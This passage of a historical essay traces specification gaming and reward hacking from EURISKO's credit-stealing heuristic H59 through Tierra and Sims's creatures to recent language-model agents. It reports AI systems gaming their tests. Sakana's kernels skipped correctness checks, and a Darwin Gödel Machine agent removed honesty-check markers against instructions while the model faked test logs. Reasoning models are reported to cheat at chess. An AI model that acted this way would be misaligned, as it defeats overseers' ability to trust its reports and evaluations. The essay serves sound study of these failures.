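Two details are relevant to H59. First, when H1 proposed a task, it attached an entry called CreditTo that contained the name "H1", so the names of heuristics due for credit were ordinary text in code that EURISKO could edit. Second, in one of the five copies, EURISKO replaced "H1" with "H1-1" inside the code that calculated the Worth of a new conjecture, so the conjecture's rating would depend on a different heuristic.

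A heuristic that put its own name on other heuristics' discoveries would have needed only a few edits of this kind, so the log makes the story of H59 more believable, although H59 itself does not appear in it. The name "H59" is also slightly odd for a heuristic that EURISKO created. EURISKO named its new heuristics after their parents, while plain numbers such as H61, H62 and H63 belonged to heuristics that Lenat typed in himself for Traveller. He may have renumbered the machine-made heuristics he kept, or the naming scheme may have changed.

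### Grading the claims

In the table, "documented at the time" means a document or program from the period directly supports the claim. "Lenat only" means the claim depends on Lenat's own summary of what happened. "Later retelling" covers claims that first appear in other people's accounts, even if Lenat was their source.

| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO's fleet won in 1981, with 96 ships | Documented at the time | Magazine report and fleet listing |
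| AM reached prime numbers through its own ratings | Documented at the time | Thesis with tidied extracts from runs; some of the code survives |
| EURISKO altered its own heuristics | Documented at the time | Log from March 1981; code that runs |
| EURISKO learned not to replace "and" with "or" in its heuristics | Lenat only | 1983 paper; the log lists a unit named HAvoid2AND, which fits |
| A second, very different fleet won in 1982 | Lenat only | 1983 paper; players accept the win but have no fleet listing |
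| Lenat deserved 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40% | Lenat only | His estimate |
| EURISKO found 200 interesting mathematical concepts | Lenat only | 1983 paper |
| H59 added its name to other heuristics' conjectures | Lenat only | One paragraph in the 1983 paper |
| Protected code solved the problem | Lenat only | The same paragraph |
| A heuristic called for the deletion of all machine-made heuristics, including itself | Lenat only | The next paragraph |
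| EURISKO simulated some 10,000 battles before the first tournament | Later retelling | Johnson |
| The organisers asked Lenat not to compete again | Later retelling | Johnson, quoting Lenat |
| A ship sank itself during the 1982 tournament | Later retelling | Traveller players; Lenat mentions only the loophole |
| H59 claimed to have created other heuristics | Later retelling | LessWrong; the 1983 paper refers to conjectures |

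The "Lenat only" claims vary widely in strength. A false claim to have won a national tournament would have been easy to expose, because dozens of people were there. Nobody outside Lenat's group witnessed H59. His account of it is more credible because he submitted it in August 1982, while the work was still going on, and presented H59 as a bug that had fooled him for a while. But it is also a good story that makes the program look clever, which gives some reason to doubt it.

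Lenat presented H59 and the self-deleting heuristic as examples of the strange bugs that could arise, so there were probably others. He could have missed less obvious ones in his morning reviews, so the two published cases are weak evidence of how often such bugs occurred.

A saved copy of the H59 unit would resolve much of the uncertainty. It should show when H59 was created and its final Worth, and its code would show exactly which record it changed. Its MyCreator slot should also contain the name of the heuristic that produced it, unless H59 had written its own name there too.

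## When were these cases recognised as one problem?

People did not begin to collect cases like H59 as examples of a single problem until the twenty-first century. Lenat presented H59 in 1983 as a strange bug in one program. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already published a general warning in *Science* in 1960 about machines that pursue the wrong purpose. His main example was checkers programs like Samuel's, and Samuel published a refutation within months.

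### Wiener's warning

Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes an article he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, which the newspaper never printed. He predicted in it that machines would do what we ask of them, which may differ from what we ought to ask. Barricelli first ran his experiments at Princeton four years later, so the warning came before all of the cases.

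In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener begins by rejecting the common assumption that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. He points out that a checkers program could clearly outplay its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He adds that its tactics could be unforeseen and that even the way it weighted its strategy showed originality.

He then argued that a machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so, and that human criticism can therefore come too late. He compared this to a car hitting a wall before the driver can react. If we cannot intervene in time, he concluded, we had better be sure that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

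One of his examples is a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Humanity would probably not survive enough real wars to train it, so the programmers would have to use a war game, with the score as a proxy for the country's real goals. If the game's rules for victory differ from those goals, the machine may sacrifice the nation's survival to win the game.

Wiener's other examples are a bottle factory that maximises production until unsaleable bottles bankrupt its owner, and several tales about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son.

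None of these is a real case of a machine pursuing the wrong purpose. The checkers program supports Wiener's claim about originality, but Samuel wanted it to win and it won. Wiener came closest when he remarked that the checkers machines were clumsy in the endgame. They used the same strategy throughout, although methods that suit a full board matter less once few pieces are left. Samuel's 1959 paper contained a better example, the footnote about a formula that gives every position the same score, but Wiener did not mention it.

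### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply, printed in *Science* on 16 September 1960 and excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from an occasional malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", which was almost word for word the assumption Wiener had rejected. Samuel held that a machine's apparent intentions are ones the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified.

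Samuel kept to this position for at least twenty years. Burck (1964) reports in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for *Fortune*, that Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, and even the way they modified them. But he thought a person would first have to show the machine how, which would require greater understanding, and so people would stay ahead of machines.

In March 1981, Samuel commented on one of Wiener's earlier papers that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and accused people who shared this view of "flaying the computer for man's failings" (Samuel, 1981). The Stanford archive that preserved these comments also holds the log from later that month in which EURISKO rewrites its own heuristics, much as Samuel had predicted in 1964.

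### Testing the two arguments

Wiener's warning about purposes does not require a machine to have a will. He had invited Samuel's objection by comparing intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters, and Samuel was right that these programs had no will and followed their instructions. But Fogel's machines still answered "not prime" every time, because the payoff and the penalty on size, both set by Fogel's group, favoured that answer.

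The phrase "put in" also fails to distinguish a procedure from its results. In the abstract of his checkers paper, Samuel describes the correct signs and relative weights of the program's terms as "unknown and unspecified". He supplied a procedure for finding weights, and the program used it to find ones he could not have written down beforehand.

H59 is especially hard to fit into Samuel's account of intentions. The computer ran the code correctly, so H59's behaviour was not a malfunction in the ordinary sense, and Lenat had not specified it in advance. The remaining option is to call it a subsidiary intention derived from Lenat's rules, but then the programmer's "intentions" would include something he was trying to stop. H59 also counts against the claim that people must understand more to build such a program. Lenat had programmed EURISKO to make new heuristics, but he still had to monitor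 this one carefully to find out what it did.

The early cases show that a program can pursue an imitation of its builder's purpose, as Wiener warned, but not that this leads to disaster. His disasters require a machine that nobody can stop in time, whereas Barricelli, Fogel's group and Lenat could all look at their results and change the rules. They lost little more than some computing time.

Wiener and Samuel also agreed on more than their tone suggests, since both blamed the person who states the purpose. In the earlier paper, from about 1952, Wiener had written that the dangers of machines were those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and Samuel quoted this in 1981 as still valid. Samuel took it as a reason to stop criticising computers, but Wiener was worried because he expected people with the power to realise their wishes to use it badly more often than well.

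### How the builders explained their own cases

Barricelli explained his parasites in biological terms. According to Dyson, he saw only a "rather subtle" distinction between an evolution experiment with numbers in a computer and one with nucleotides in a laboratory. On that view, a parasite was further evidence that the experiment resembled life. By 1963 he was arguing that evolution might involve an intelligence alien to ours. He changed the copying rule when parasites stopped evolution, but he did not describe the rule as a poor measure of cooperation.

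Fogel's group came closest to the modern explanation, because they blamed the payoff and wrote a new one, but they did not give a general warning.

Lenat called H59 a bug, but he wrote that it was hard to prevent "this generic type of finessing" of EURISKO's evaluation mechanism. So he saw that other heuristics could do the same. He does not seem to have applied this idea beyond EURISKO's ratings. His 1983 paper treats the Traveller loopholes as a success and H59 as a nuisance.

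The documented links between these programs mostly concern credit assignment. Minsky discussed both Friedberg's and Samuel's programs in a 1961 survey, and Holland acknowledged Samuel's work in 1985. Minsky and Holland asked how to divide the credit for a result, and assumed that the result was worth having. Lenat mentions no predecessors in his paragraph on H59, although Wiener's warning and Barricelli's parasites had both been in print for more than twenty years.

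### Goodhart and Campbell

Social scientists reached a similar idea independently in the 1970s. Officials had found stable statistical relationships between the money supply and other quantities, and hoped to use them to control the economy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked in a 1975 paper that any such relationship tends to collapse once a government tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

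In 1976, writing about the evaluation of social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more others will corrupt it and the more it will distort what it is supposed to monitor. For example, police under pressure to reduce crime may record offences under less serious headings, and teachers whose pay depends on test results may teach the answers to the test.

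Both of them described people who react to a policy. Nothing in Fogel's machines reacted to the payoff, so the same law does not obviously apply to them. Suppose, though, that a ministry ranks a hundred schools by exam results every year and makes the rest copy the teaching materials of the top ten. By a clerical accident, one school's workbook contains questions from the real exam, and nobody there has noticed. The school still comes out near the top, and the ministry spreads the workbook to the others. Selection on a measure is enough to spread whatever exploits it, though people who respond to incentives will usually find and spread such exploits faster.

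Most of the early programs predate this idea. Samuel's checkers paper, Barricelli's work on Tac-Tix and Fogel's book had all appeared by 1966. Only Lenat could have used it, and he explained H59 without it. Lehman and colleagues explicitly connected it to digital evolution in 2018.

### EURISKO becomes a warning

The first retellings treated EURISKO's bugs as amusing signs of intelligence. Kenyon quotes Richard Forsyth, a writer on expert systems, who credits the program with "a rudimentary self-consciousness". In his version, EURISKO noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own and created a rule to delete anything machine-made, but luckily the first rule it erased was the new one. Lenat had written only that the rule was *one of* the first deleted. Forsyth's change makes the story funnier and removes the possibility that EURISKO lost useful heuristics before the rule deleted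 itself.

Steve Omohundro gave EURISKO a more serious role in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain tendencies unless their builders counteract them. Two of these are to protect the system's *utility function*, a formula that ranks outcomes by desirability, and to prevent the corruption of whatever measures that utility.

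Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses a chess-playing robot to explain the danger. The robot counts its wins in a register, a small piece of memory. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can add to the number without ever playing. This is called *wireheading*, after rats that ignored food and kept pressing a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres. If the robot's goal is to win games, changing the register does not help it.

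In the paper, Omohundro uses H59 as a real example of such corruption, describing it as a "parasite" that looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. Lenat had written about highly rated conjectures, so the version with rules was circulating by 2008. LessWrong has a similar version, in which some of EURISKO's heuristics "resembled viruses". Both versions use biological terms, as Barricelli had, but neither mentions him.

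H59 fits the story of the register well, since both involve changing a record without changing the real result. It is weaker evidence for Omohundro's prediction that advanced systems will protect their own measures. EURISKO did not protect its ratings, so Lenat had to. Omohundro was also describing systems that can model the future effects of changing themselves, which EURISKO could not do. H59 arose from code edits and a rising rating, though the comparison with an addicted rat can make it look like temptation.

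His remedy, to define the goal by what we want to happen in the world, is also harder to apply than the chess example suggests, because a won game is easy to define. Lenat wanted EURISKO to make valuable discoveries, but the program had to calculate their value from something in its memory.

### The names and the lists

The term "reward hacking" became common after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. It comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from a numerical reward, and it means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. "Specification gaming" is broader. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, used it in 2018 as the title of a public list of examples. She and her colleagues later defined it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended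 outcome. "Specification gaming" suits Fogel's constant answer better, because that case did not involve reinforcement learning.

Lehman and colleagues published their collection in the same year as Krakovna's list. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had published a collection of such anecdotes from digital evolution before. Researchers usually treated these results as obstacles, fixed the bug and continued, so the stories survived mainly in conversation. They sorted their anecdotes into four groups:

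- fitness functions that asked for something other than what the experimenter meant
- runs that revealed unknown bugs in software or hardware
- solutions that were better than the experimenter had thought possible
- solutions that resembled those found in nature

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" is mostly about surprises, including pleasant ones, and only its first group of cases and part of its second involve exploiting a measure. Like Wiener, though, it compares that problem to a genie that grants a request literally.

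"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" collects first-hand accounts, with the people behind each selected story as co-authors, which left little room for the early cases. Barricelli had died in 1993 and Lawrence Fogel in 2007. The co-authors include Thomas Ray and Karl Sims but not Lenat, so the contributors' own experience goes back only to the early 1990s.

Krakovna's list has two entries for EURISKO but none for Barricelli, Friedberg, Samuel or Fogel. The first entry describes a game-playing agent that gains points by inserting its name as the author of valuable items. This merges two separate stories. The agent was really H59, one heuristic inside the program, and the points were its Worth, not a game score. The second entry describes the Traveller fleets as huge numbers of stationary and defenceless ships, much as Malcolm Gladwell had in *The New Yorker* in 2009. But the main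 ships of 1981 had heavy armour, and most of the 1982 fleet was very fast. The entries are right that the program exploited a record in one case and the rules in the other, but both are misleading about how it did so.

### Does the later name distort the history?

A historian could object to grouping these cases together. Barricelli was testing a theory about the origin of complex life, and Lenat was trying to automate discovery. Neither was working on "specification gaming", and if we use that term for their work, we may mistake our own concerns for theirs. Quentin Skinner, a historian of ideas, argued in 1969 that we should not say that people meant or did something if they could never have accepted the description as correct.

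Two later accounts judge Norbert Wiener by his place in a debate that began long after his death in 1964. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a LessWrong post, remarks on the strong overlap between the 1960 article and the site's discussions of AI risk. Pessimists Archive also sees him as a forerunner of today's warnings, but treats his prophecies as failed.

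A mechanism can exist before anyone names it, just as doctors can find tuberculosis in a skeleton from before anyone knew of bacteria. To identify the exploitation of a measure, we need to know what the program selected on, what its builder wanted and whether the two diverged. We can answer all three questions from documents of the time, without using any modern term. Barricelli could have accepted such a description of his parasites, because it is nearly his own.

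This reply fits some cases better than others. Lenat clearly did not want a heuristic to claim credit for conjectures it had not made. The goal of Fogel's group is less clear because we have to infer it from how they changed the payoff. The modern name can also hide something the builder cared about. If we describe Barricelli's parasites only as a failure of specification, we leave out his observation that a parasite could become a useful gene.

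The objection applies more strongly to the choice of cases. Anyone who searches old papers for exploited measures will pass over the runs in which the measure worked, such as Fogel's predictors for the repeating pattern. Unpublished cases create the opposite bias. If researchers in the 1950s and 1960s fixed such bugs and moved on, as Lehman and colleagues say their own field usually did, most cases from that period were never published.

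## Which of these failures recur in later self-improving systems?

Free riding, loopholes, tampering and degenerate solutions have all recurred since EURISKO. The later cases are easier to examine than H59 because their builders usually described the exploit in detail, and some published the programs.

### Free riding in Tierra

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wanted to recreate the sudden diversification of life on Earth about 600 million years ago. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he explains that he skipped the origin of life and started with an 80-instruction program that did nothing but copy itself. He put one copy into a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions, gave each program its own simulated processor, and let random errors change the code.

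Programs in Tierra find code by looking for a label, not by going to a numbered address. In the original program, the label 1100 marked the start of the copying section and 1110 the end of the program. To reproduce, the program found its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved that much memory and ran the copying section.

A single error can turn this program into the parent of a parasite. If the third digit of the copying label flips, 1100 becomes 1110, and the program reads the start of its copying section as its own end. It then calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so the daughter has no copying section. When the daughter tries to reproduce, its search for the label 1100 continues into the surrounding memory. If a complete program is close enough, the daughter's processor runs that program's copying section.

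This parasite cannot reproduce alone, but it does very well among complete programs because it has less to copy. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, reports that such parasites replicated almost twice as fast as their hosts. The original program executed 813 instructions for each copy after the first, or about ten for every instruction copied. At that rate, a parasite of 45 instructions would need about 460 per copy.

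The parasite's speed also depended on how Tierra divided processor time. Equal turns favour short programs, but Ray could make each turn proportional to the program's length. The parasite would then get 45/80 as much time as its host, which would cancel most of its advantage. Barricelli had likewise changed his copying rule to stop parasites from reproducing faster than the organisms around them.

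Both kinds of parasite multiplied by using something their neighbours provided and giving nothing back. But Barricelli's parasites often destroyed their hosts, while Ray's 45-instruction parasite and the original program settled into a stable cycle. One possible reason is that Ray's parasite used its own processor time to run its host's code, so the host lost little except space.

Later programs exploited the parasites in turn. One type differed from the original in 19 instructions. When a parasite ran this program's copying section, the code replaced the parasite's stored location and length with those of the program. The parasite then used its processor time to copy that program instead of itself, and the parasites died out. Shorter programs then evolved that could reproduce only in groups, by passing control from one neighbour to the next, until a cheater of 27 instructions appeared between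 them and took over the processor as control was being passed.

All this happened even though Tierra had a form of write protection, which, like Lenat's remedy for H59, forbade some changes. A program could change only its own memory and the block it had reserved for its daughter, but it could read and run any other program's code. This protection kept programs from overwriting one another but did not prevent free riding, because a parasite uses its host's code without altering it.

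Unlike Barricelli, Ray did not try to hold the parasites back. He had hoped for a variety of interacting organisms, so he counted the parasites as a success. The same mechanism can therefore be a failure or a success, depending on what the builder hoped for.

### Loopholes in simulated physics

Karl Sims's virtual creatures had an explicit score. Each creature consisted of jointed blocks and a network of simple elements that controlled its muscles. Sims typically evolved populations of 300, tested each creature for perhaps ten simulated seconds, and kept the best fifth to produce the next generation.

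Sims scored walking creatures by their horizontal speed. A tall creature can move fast for a moment by falling over, so he let every creature collapse and come to rest before the test began. He could foresee this loophole because falling is familiar, but errors in the simulated physics were harder to foresee. In some runs, a mistake in how the program handled momentum let creatures move forward by hitting themselves with their own paddles. In the real world, these forces would cancel out and the creatures would stay in place.

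In the paddle case, the fitness function correctly measured the creature's speed, but the simulated physics was wrong. EURISKO's fleets similarly won real games under rules that only loosely resembled war. Sims concluded that evolving creatures would inevitably find any error that supplied free energy, even one caused by rounding. He considered this an amusing, though not always practical, way to find bugs. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims offers a video of outtakes that includes "unexpected methods of cheating".

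### Loopholes in tests of code

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics chips, and a *kernel* is a small program that runs on such a chip. The system took an operation written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and used a language model to translate it into a kernel. An evolutionary search then looked for faster kernels that gave the same results as the original operation.

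Sakana AI claimed that kernels from its AI CUDA Engineer ran 10 to 100 times faster than the PyTorch versions. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had avoided the correctness test. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then confirmed that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it skip the check in a number of cases.

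A kernel that doesn't have to be correct can be extremely fast because it can skip the computation. The exploit was tampering if the kernel changed the checking code or the recorded scores, and a loophole otherwise. The distinction is less clear here than in Sims's case, because the kernel ran on the same computer as the code that tested it, while a simulated creature could affect only the simulated world.

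Sakana AI had tested its kernels on KernelBench, a public set of tasks that had its own loopholes. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), a follow-up by researchers at the company, describes kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, and proposes a stricter test. *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which made the benchmark, lists the common exploits and tightens the tests. One exploit is a degenerate solution, in which the model calls an existing PyTorch function instead of writing a kernel. Like Fogel's machines that always answered "not prime", such a program gives acceptable output without doing the task.

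Published exploits can also cause trouble for later researchers. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares newer kernels with those in Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, the team reviewed the fastest kernel that the archive marked as correct. If that kernel gamed the test or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and tried the next fastest. They had to start with the most suspicious kernels, because a false speedup puts a kernel near the top of the ranking.

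### Tampering in the Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system begins with one coding agent, a language model plus ordinary code that gives it tools and instructions. The model stays fixed, but the agent can rewrite the code around it.

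In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A language model suggests an improvement based on the agent's logs from earlier tests, and the agent edits its own code to implement it. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on one programming benchmark had risen from 20% to 50%. Agents evolved on one benchmark also did better on another that the search had never used, so the gains were not just exploits of a single test.

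The exploit appeared in a separate experiment on honesty. The language model sometimes wrote a convincing log of tests it had never run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent later read these logs and concluded that the tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored agents on how well they prevented such false reports. They checked the model's own text for markers that the agent's code added to the record of every real tool call. Finding the markers there meant that the model had imitated a tool call without making one.

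One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two changes to its code. It had removed the markers the check relied on, despite an explicit instruction not to, so the false reports continued undetected. Another agent made real progress on the problem but scored 1.67, so the measure ranked it below the agent that had disabled the check.

H59 had added a false entry to a record and this agent removed a true one, but in both cases the scoring procedure worked as written and depended on data that the program could change. Zhang and colleagues had already protected more than Lenat had at first, since the agents could not edit the code that selected parents or see the checking functions while modifying themselves. But the markers were in the agents' own code, so hiding the checking functions did not protect the markers.

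Zhang and colleagues found the exploit because the archive kept every change to every agent, whereas Lenat had to monitor H59 while it ran. For future systems, Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest and halt it, similar to Lenat's protected code. To deal with the missing markers, that part would also have to write the record itself.

Other developers have instead built systems that avoid the limits protected code places on self-improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two, HyperAgents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making changes can itself be changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, Live-SWE-agent, that alters its own tools while working on a task.

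### How often does it happen?

The early record consists of single cases, but researchers have begun to measure how often such failures occur. The largest numbers come from *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026), which used a language model to examine the changes that four self-improving systems had made in their published runs.

| System | What it changes | Rounds with at least one finding |
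|---|---|---|
| ADAS | New agents, designed by an agent that stays fixed | 84.6% |
| HyperAgents | The agent and the procedure for changing it | 73.6% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | 63.1% |
| AFlow | The sequence of steps in a workflow | 18.3% |

Wang and colleagues count any change that breaks an obligation, such as losing track of which version produced a result, and define their categories without reference to intention. These figures are therefore not rates of deliberate cheating, and the paper's "tampering" category is broader than the kind H59 represents.

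The auditor also makes mistakes. It caught 74.9% of the bad edits that Wang and colleagues had planted and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If it flagged ordinary harmless edits at the same rate, a round with ten of them would produce at least one false finding nearly half the time. It probably does better on ordinary edits, because the planted harmless ones closely resembled bad ones, but the percentages in the table are rough.

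Bad changes also lasted. The final best agents of HyperAgents carried an average of 5.2 findings and those of the Darwin Gödel Machine 3.5, some inherited from the first ten rounds. A bad change may survive because it raises the score, or because it arrived with a good one and the system selects whole agents. Friedberg's useless instructions earned credit in the same way whenever they were part of a successful program.

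*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study included in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), measured exploitation more directly. Agents optimised code against tests they could use, and the researchers then evaluated the code on tasks they had held back. In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the visible score improved but the real performance did not. According to its abstract, the study covered three leading models and thousands of runs. Some of these gaps may come from code that merely fitted the visible tests too closely.

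Exploitation can also decline as a system improves itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a line of agents that a system selected only for their grades on research tasks. On kernel tasks not used in selection, the first agent exploited the measure 55% of the time, a later agent 39%, and a still later one 32%. An agent designed by people did so 39% of the time. The study does not identify which changes caused the decline. A single line of descent cannot establish a trend, but this one counts against the idea that selecting for a score must increase exploitation.

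### The case that it is the same phenomenon

By definition, whether a candidate exploits a measure does not depend on how the candidate arose. The definition therefore applies equally to the early programs, which had few parts and mostly varied blindly, and to recent language models, which can read a description of a test, and often its code, and reason about how to pass it.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly argues that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. A kernel that skips its work makes a speed test useless whether a model planned the shortcut or a random edit produced it.

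The details of the cases also support this view. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same weak point as EURISKO, a record that the rated program could rewrite. An engineer who knew only the story of H59 could have predicted that hiding the checking code would not be enough. Comments in the agent's new code describe its change to the markers as a switch to a more structured record and do not mention the check, so the change may not have been the sabotage it looks like. The agent may have tidied up its log and then received a better score as a result, which would be very close to what happened in the early programs.

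Selection can also produce tampering that nobody asked for. *Steering RL Training* describes a small language model that received rewards for solving programming problems. The training environment contained a loophole, and during training the model learned, without being shown how, to interfere with the function that tested its answers. But even a small model starts with some knowledge of what test code is for, so the variation was not blind.

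### The case that it is only an analogy

The strongest evidence on the other side also comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exploited the honesty score more often when they could see the checking functions. Hiding a test would make no difference to random mutation, which cannot use information about the test. Barricelli's parasites, for example, would have evolved the same way even if his copying rule had been written in every square of the ring. So at least some of the recent exploits depend on information about the evaluator. It is unclear how many, because Zhang and colleagues give no figures for the difference.

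The agent also differs from the early programs in that it had been told to leave the markers alone and removed them anyway. Nobody could have given such an instruction to a number in Barricelli's ring or to H59, so we can't learn from the early cases why a system fails to follow instructions or how to prevent it.

Language models can also find an exploit without any search over generations. Import AI reports that reasoning models sometimes cheat at chess when they would otherwise lose. Their earlier training had selected for performance on other tasks, so the trick had to come from the models' own reasoning. Samuel's program could learn to rate positions badly, but it couldn't cheat this way because it could only output legal moves.

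Informed changes can also reach exploits that random ones almost never would. Ray had to invent a special language for Tierra because random changes to ordinary machine code nearly always break it. A language model can rewrite a dozen lines of ordinary code at once without breaking the program. It is therefore risky to use the early programs to estimate the danger from later ones. Friedberg's machine needed hundreds of thousands of attempts to solve a trivial task, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached its false perfect score in two changes.

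*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) addresses part of this question mathematically by studying limits on using an evaluator to certify that a program's changes are safe. It argues that these limits still apply when a search over many proposals replaces certification, if the proposals can adapt to the evaluator. A model that reads its test logs clearly meets that condition. A population of mutating programs also meets it, even though a single random mutation does not, because the evaluator determines which mutations survive over many generations. This suggests that the two differ more in how fast and how far they can adapt than in kind.

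The early cases are the best guide to later systems for failures that come from selection or from a program's access to the record of its own success. These failures do not depend on what produces the changes, and the same remedies apply, namely keeping the record out of the system's reach and testing on something the search has not used. The early cases are a much weaker guide to how quickly an exploit will appear, how elaborate it will be, or whether a model will obey a prohibition.

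Researchers could separate the two influences by running the same system with random edits and with a language model's edits, each with the checking code visible and hidden. Visibility should make no difference to the random edits, so any difference it makes in the language model's runs would measure how much the model's access to the checking code contributes. The experiment would probably need a forgiving language like Ray's, because random edits to ordinary code rarely produce a program that runs.
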